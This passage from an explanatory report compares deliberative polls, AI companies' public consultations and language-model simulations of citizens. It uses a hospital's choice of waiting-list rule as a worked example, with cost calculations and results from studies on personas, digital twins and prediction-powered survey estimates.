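Some of these shifts are large, but on all 33 questions about the glasses, the side that led before discussion still led afterwards. The biggest fall in any lead was about 14 percentage points. A hospital that wanted to know only which side was ahead could have skipped the discussion. Discussion mattered more for other purposes. For example, if the decision required a majority of everyone asked, discussion would have changed the result on having no rules in public, where opposition rose from 48 to 65 percent.

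The Lab surveyed its control group before and after the event, but the report compares only the two groups' starting views, so some of the change could have happened without the discussion. Participants also learned less than the phrase "considered opinion" suggests. The share who knew what "hallucination" means for a language model rose from 38 to 55 percent, but the share who knew what kind of data these models use rose only from 12 to 13 percent.

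Across ten national samples in Meta's forums since 2023, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose by between 1 and 12 points after discussion. In the United States, it rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in 2023 and from 38.2 to 47.2 percent in 2025. The US starting figure was nearly 12 points lower in 2025, a larger change than discussion produced in either year. The forums covered different products, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that an old deliberative poll may be a worse guide than a new ordinary one.

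Control groups need to be fairly large. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. The event also had 52 participants from Colorado, with a control group of 67. If these were simple random samples, a gap of up to 9 percentage points between the two national groups' final answers could easily be due to chance, as could a gap of up to 18 points in Colorado. Tracking how each person's answers change gives a more precise estimate.

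### What AI developers have asked the public

AI companies have used several of these methods to find out how people want their products to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

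OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to its rules. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company kept the final decision and didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. The 80 percent figure may also be too high, because the model that applied the rules had already learned from data about human preferences. Participants ranked responses individually, so the survey measured current opinion. OpenAI says that more consequential changes would need more deliberation.

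Meta has mostly used deliberative polls. Its October 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108 (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). A 2024 forum on AI agents had about 900 participants in five countries (Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*).

In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky tasks if the agent had to get approval before the final step. These results show when participants wanted an AI system to hand over a decision, but not how carefully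 people would check what they approve. Users of Claude Code, for instance, approved nearly all of its requests for permission.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists these findings but names no product or policy that changed as a result. The companies may have used them internally. In an earlier exercise, by contrast, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help write principles for AI and then trained a language model on the result, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes.

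Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes the largest of these exercises, in which the company asked 81,000 users of its Claude models in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. This is a good way to collect ideas from users. But it is the least like a vote, because people who don't use Claude, including those who avoid AI altogether, had no chance to answer, and a large sample can't make up for that.

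### Buying the cheap answer first

The hospital can commission the poll first and convene the panel only if the poll leaves enough doubt to justify the panel's cost.

Suppose the managers are 70 percent sure that the panel would choose "pain first". The panel costs $300,000, and applying a rule it would reject does $2 million of harm. A poll costs $20,000, and its majority matches the panel's verdict 85 percent of the time, whichever verdict that is. The poll will favour "pain first" with a probability of

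0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64

If the poll favours "pain first", the chance that the panel would choose the same rule rises to 0.595/0.64, or 93 percent. Adopting that rule would then do about $141,000 of expected harm, which is less than the panel costs, so the hospital should adopt it. If the poll favours "longest wait first", the chance that the panel would agree is only 71 percent. Acting on the poll would then do about $583,000 of expected harm, which is more than the panel costs, so the hospital should convene the panel.

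| Plan | Expected cost, including harm |
|---|---|
| Managers decide alone | $600,000 |
| Follow the poll | $320,000 |
| Convene the panel | $300,000 |
| Poll first, then the panel if the poll disagrees with the managers | $218,000 |

The poll is wrong too often to replace the panel, but it saves $82,000 on average by showing when the panel isn't needed. If the poll matched the panel only 70 percent of the time, either result would leave the hospital too uncertain to skip the panel, so it would always convene the panel and waste $20,000 on the poll.

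The hospital can also use the size of the lead in a poll to decide whether to convene the panel. In the forum on AI glasses, no lead of 15 points or more disappeared after discussion. That suggests convening the panel when the poll is close, although one forum on one subject is a weak basis for choosing a cutoff.

### When discussion would overturn the poll

The plan's main weakness is the 85 percent figure, which the hospital has no good way to measure. It may be far too high for a question most people know little about. Suppose residents don't realise that "pain first" would leave some patients waiting indefinitely, and many would change their minds if they knew. The poll might then match the panel only 40 percent of the time. If the managers rely on the 85 percent figure anyway, the plan's expected cost rises from $218,000 to $542,000, and convening the panel at once would have been much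 better.

The managers' own estimate may contain the same error. If they are 70 percent sure of "pain first" because that is what residents usually tell them, a poll of residents adds less evidence than the calculation assumes.

Many "don't know" answers are a warning sign. In South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll, for example, over a third of participants began undecided. The hospital could also give a random half of the poll's respondents a short, balanced briefing before they answer. With 500 people in each half, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points between the two halves' answers would probably not be due to chance, and the hospital could then convene the panel even if the poll agreed with the managers. This comparison can show the effect of new facts but not of discussion.

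The plan also has selective feedback, since the hospital never finds out when the poll and the managers are both wrong. The hospital could correct this by convening the panel on a random tenth of the questions where the poll matches the managers' judgment. On the original figures, this would add about $10,200 to the expected cost of each question.

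## Can a language model predict the verdict instead of convening people?

A language model can play a hundred residents, let them argue about the waiting list and count their votes within hours. That would cost far less than the citizens' panel or a poll, so even a fairly rough simulation might be worth having. Researchers have tried three kinds of simulated person:

- A persona is an invented person, such as a 62-year-old woman from Busan who left school at 18. The model answers as it thinks she would.
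- A digital twin stands for a real person. The model reads that person's answers to earlier questions and predicts their answers to new ones.
- A digital representative takes a real person's place at one step of a group procedure. Its designers want the procedure to end as it would have if the person had taken part.

### Personas and national surveys

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested personas in South Korea. They took 640 invented citizens, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. A model read each profile and chose between two positions on eight policy questions. The researchers then compared the results with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol:

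| Position | Survey | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% |
| Use stronger penalties before voluntary efforts to protect the environment | 54% | 43% |
| Offer parents flexible work before higher leave pay | 61% | 100% |
| Help families with tax breaks before cash | 56% | 11% |
| Loosen income limits on home loans before reserving more housing for families | 53% | 98% |

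Across the eight questions, the personas were off by an average of 31 percentage points. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points. American personas were off by about as much, with an average of 33 points for GPT-6-sol.

The personas were also too alike. Some survey questions originally asked people to pick their top two from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4 to 8 percent of the time, while two personas who shared those traits did so 46 to 47 percent of the time. The personas did not show which groups favoured a position more, as they matched the direction of the difference between two groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

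GPT-6-sol was off by 41 points with no profile and by 30 points with four demographic facts. The life stories brought no further improvement.

To predict a verdict, a simulation only has to get the majority right. On the three questions where at least 60 percent of survey respondents took one side, the personas' majority matched the respondents' for all six models. On the five closer questions, it matched in only 10 of 30 cases. Overall, it matched in 28 of 48 cases, or 58 percent.

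Suppose a simulation matched the hospital panel's verdicts at that rate of 58 percent. The managers are 70 percent sure of "pain first". If the simulation agreed with them, they would become 76 percent sure, which is still below the 85 percent at which they could skip the panel. The simulation would have to match at least 71 percent of verdicts to affect their decision, so this one would be no use to them, even if it were free. Eight survey questions are too few to establish the real rate, but the results give the hospital little reason to expect a higher one.

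### Do simulated citizens listen to each other?

A panel's verdict also depends on discussion. Jang and colleagues put agents playing personas into groups of six, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read everything said so far and spoke once. The researchers asked each agent privately for its position before the debate and after every round.

They then repeated the exercise as a "sealed monologue", in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of agents changed sides in the debates and 39 to 44 percent in the monologues. In five of the six models, the average final split differed by less than half an agent between the two versions. Hearing the others did affect some groups, but mostly on the question about penalties, the only one that had divided GPT-6-sol's personas.

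The agents may have been drifting towards positions the model already tended to produce. On six of seven questions, groups ended up close together whether they began unanimously for, evenly split or unanimously against, usually on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey.

How often agents changed sides also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. About half of GPT-6-sol's agents normally did, but almost none did when the first-round prompt stated their starting position. A hospital could therefore change how often its simulated panelists switch sides by adding or removing one sentence.

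Reading the transcripts would not reveal the problem, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points.

### The Shin-Kori test

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers later released data from the first survey, which they had used to select the panel. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from these records, matching the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and political party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six.

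This table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side:

| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
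| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

The real panel ended with 59 percent for resuming, while the agents ended with a majority for halting under all six models. The sealed monologues also ended with majorities for halting. When asked directly, every model correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming, but the agents' majorities did not reflect this.

Agents also gave little weight to one another's arguments. In a separate test, GPT-6-sol's agents read an argument against their own position. When the prompt presented the argument as their own last statement, 93 percent switched sides. The share was 75 percent when the prompt named no source, 34 percent when it named an expert, and 18 percent when it named another participant.

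The models did better at comparing groups. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points at the start, the models identified the group more in favour of resuming in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their estimates of each group's support were still off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

Results also improved when the researchers told agents which side their real counterpart had taken in the first survey. Five of the six models then produced a small majority for resuming, mostly because agents kept to the side they were given. A hospital that already had everyone's answers would not need to simulate a poll.

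The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Each profile had only five facts, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so they answered without working through the question first. The real panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators, while the agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. But five of the six models were already significantly wrong before the discussion began, so its short length can't explain those errors. Richer profiles or reasoning might reduce them, though one poll isn't enough to measure how often a simulation picks the right winner.

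### Simulated groups agree too often

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language-model agents to replay 100 recorded discussions of a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion.

Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 percent ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups did so 85 percent of the time with a DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat mode and 96 percent in its reasoning mode, gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points. A comparison of 98 groups, using only answers that people had submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

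Shao chose these comparisons after seeing the results. His preregistered comparison gave gaps of 62 and 72 points, but it counted the old answers of the people who never spoke, about a fifth of participants. The smaller figures seem fairer to the agents.

Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, but 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

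The agents in chat mode depended heavily on one another, unlike those in the Korean debates. Full agreement fell from 87 to 31 percent when they could not see the others' messages. Simulated people may therefore pay too little attention to their peers in one setting and follow them too readily in another. Shao's results come from one puzzle and mainly one model, although a smaller Qwen model also agreed too often. If the hospital's panel needed 80 percent support to recommend a rule, a simulation that agreed too often would recommend rules that the real panel would leave unresolved.

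### Models of particular people

A digital twin is based on much more information than a persona. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. The people and their twins then completed 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article.

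The researchers used two main measures, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
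| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but made no clear difference to accuracy. For a vote count, the average matters more than any one person's answer. The twins' average differed from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people.

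Earlier results look much better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews with 1,000 people. The twins predicted these people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues reported 88 percent for behavioural economics experiments, with twins built from the same data that Peng and colleagues later used.

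These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, since even random answers scored 0.629 in the later study. Park and colleagues also found a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure just by giving the typical answer to each question. The interviews may also contain more useful information than the questionnaires, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

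### A representative for one step of a procedure

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that a representative has to lead to an equally good outcome as the person it stands for, but need not use the same words. If Q(ω) is how much each participant values an outcome ω, a representative is better the less the expected value of Q(ω) changes when it takes the person's place.

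They tried this on a procedure for finding consensus:

1. Three to five people in the UK each write an opinion on a political question.
2. A mediator, which is also a language model, drafts a statement they might all accept.
3. Each person writes a critique of the draft.
4. The mediator revises the statement.

The representatives replaced people only at step 3. Jarrett and colleagues trained them on critiques from 1,332 sessions and tested them on 330 sessions with different people and questions. Each representative read one person's opinion and the draft statement, then wrote a critique. The mediator revised the statement, and another model estimated how much each person would agree with it.

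Replacing some or all of a group's members with trained representatives lowered estimated agreement little or not at all, but untrained models lowered it significantly. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger trained model's response included the same worry, while the response from its untrained version cast doubt on having the tax at all.

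This result is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy because the people had already stated their opinions and the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. No human judged the final statements. Jarrett and colleagues intend representatives for testing procedures and do not advocate using them to replace people who are accountable for a decision. Before panel members arrive, a hospital could use representatives to compare ways of drafting the panel's recommendation.

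### How a biased prediction can improve a poll

Prediction-powered inference combines simulated answers with real ones. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give this formula for estimating an average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

The first part averages the model's predictions f for N people in a large file that records facts such as age and income, but not opinions. The second part averages the differences between the real answers Y of the n people in the survey and the model's predictions for them.

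Suppose the hospital has basic facts about 100,000 residents and polls 1,000 of them. The model predicts that 70 percent of all residents favour "pain first". For the 1,000 in the poll, it predicts 71 percent, but only 56 percent favour it. The estimate for all residents is 70 + (56 − 71), or 55 percent.

The model's predictions are 15 points too high, but this error appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out. The predictions still help because they suggest that the poll, by chance, reached slightly too many people of the kind who favour "pain first", so the formula lowers the estimate from 56 to 55 percent.

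The gain in precision depends on R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. If the file is very large and the predictions are properly scaled, a poll of n people becomes as precise as an ordinary poll of

n / (1 − R²)

If a model's predictions have an R² of 0.10, a poll of 1,000 people that uses them is as precise as a poll of 1,111 without the predictions. With an R² of 0.40, it is as precise as a poll of 1,667. A twin whose answers have a correlation of 0.20 with the real ones has an R² of 0.04, so the poll would be as precise as one of 1,042.

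Weak predictions can make a poll's estimate less precise if they are used at full weight. If those twins' answers vary as much as people's do, the differences between the twins' answers and the real ones have 1.6 times the variance of the real answers alone. Using the predictions unscaled would make the poll only as precise as one of 625 people, so the hospital should multiply the predictions by 0.2 first.

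*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on two opinion questions and one about diet. Its four simulation methods had average errors of 35 to 86 percent before correction. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a tuned weight on the simulated answers reduced this to between 3 and 5 percent. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. The simulations increased the effective sample size by at most 14 percent, and at full weight they reduced it by about a third or more.

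Human answers can also train the model, but the same answers can't both train and correct it. With 1,000 answers to divide, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, combined with census data. Models trained on people's past answers increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7 to 12 percent. The best language models increased it by less than 3 percent. If a poll of 1,000 people costs $20,000, a gain of 2.8 percent is equivalent to 28 more interviews, which would cost $560.

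Language models have an advantage on new questions because they don't need past answers to them. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a model trained on 1,000 answers. There would probably be no past answers to the hospital's question about pain and waiting.

The method corrects the model's bias but not any bias in who answers the poll. It also estimates an average of individual opinions. To predict verdicts this way, the hospital would need many past verdicts to compare with the model's predictions, and it doesn't have them.

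### Spreading human answers over several questions

A poll with several questions doesn't have to put each one to the same number of people. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that the number of people asked question q should be proportional to

√(w × A / c)

where w is the question's importance, c is the cost of each answer, and A is the variation that remains after making the best use of the model's predictions.

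Suppose the hospital can buy 1,000 answers to two equally important questions. A is 0.24 for the first question, which divides residents and is hard for the model to predict, and 0.06 for the second. The square roots of these values are in a ratio of two to one, so the hospital should ask 667 people the first question and 333 the second. The total squared error is then 10 percent lower than if it asked 500 people each question.

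The hospital doesn't know A before the poll. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimate it from the wording of the question, using earlier surveys for which they have both human and simulated answers. In two sets of survey data, their full method reduced the average squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 percent, compared with splitting respondents equally between questions and using no language model. Most of the gain came from moving respondents between questions. Part of the gain might not need a language model, since a rule from 1934 already assigns more respondents to questions on which people's answers vary more.

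The model's predictions did not help on 26 of 68 questions in one set and 40 of 133 in the other, where the best weight on them was zero.

### Where a simulation is useful

None of this evidence supports replacing the panel with a simulation. Even if a simulation were accurate, there could still be reasons to consult the people whose verdict it predicts. For now, simulations seem better suited to work in which mistakes do little harm and people check the result.

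Finding arguments is a good example. During a debate, GPT-6-sol's agents went from giving an average of 2.3 distinct reasons each to 4.1, and about three-quarters of them gave reasons for both sides. Staff preparing evidence for the panel could check a list of these reasons for objections they had missed, such as the risk that "pain first" leaves some patients waiting indefinitely. A useless argument takes them a minute to read. Jang and colleagues couldn't test whether the agents' arguments cover those that real people would make, because their surveys recorded only opinions, so the hospital should still ask patients for their own arguments.

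Simulations can also help the hospital decide how to word a question. Hullman and colleagues describe researchers who simulate a study to find confusing instructions or choose between designs, then test the best version on people. The test on people is necessary because simulations can show effects that people don't. According to their summary of work by Cui and colleagues, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects in 156 experiments, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none.

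Using simulated agreement to choose which questions the panel hears would be riskier. GPT-6-sol's personas were unanimous about flexible work for parents, while real Koreans split 61 to 39. A hospital that dropped every question its simulated residents agreed on could easily drop one that divides real residents.
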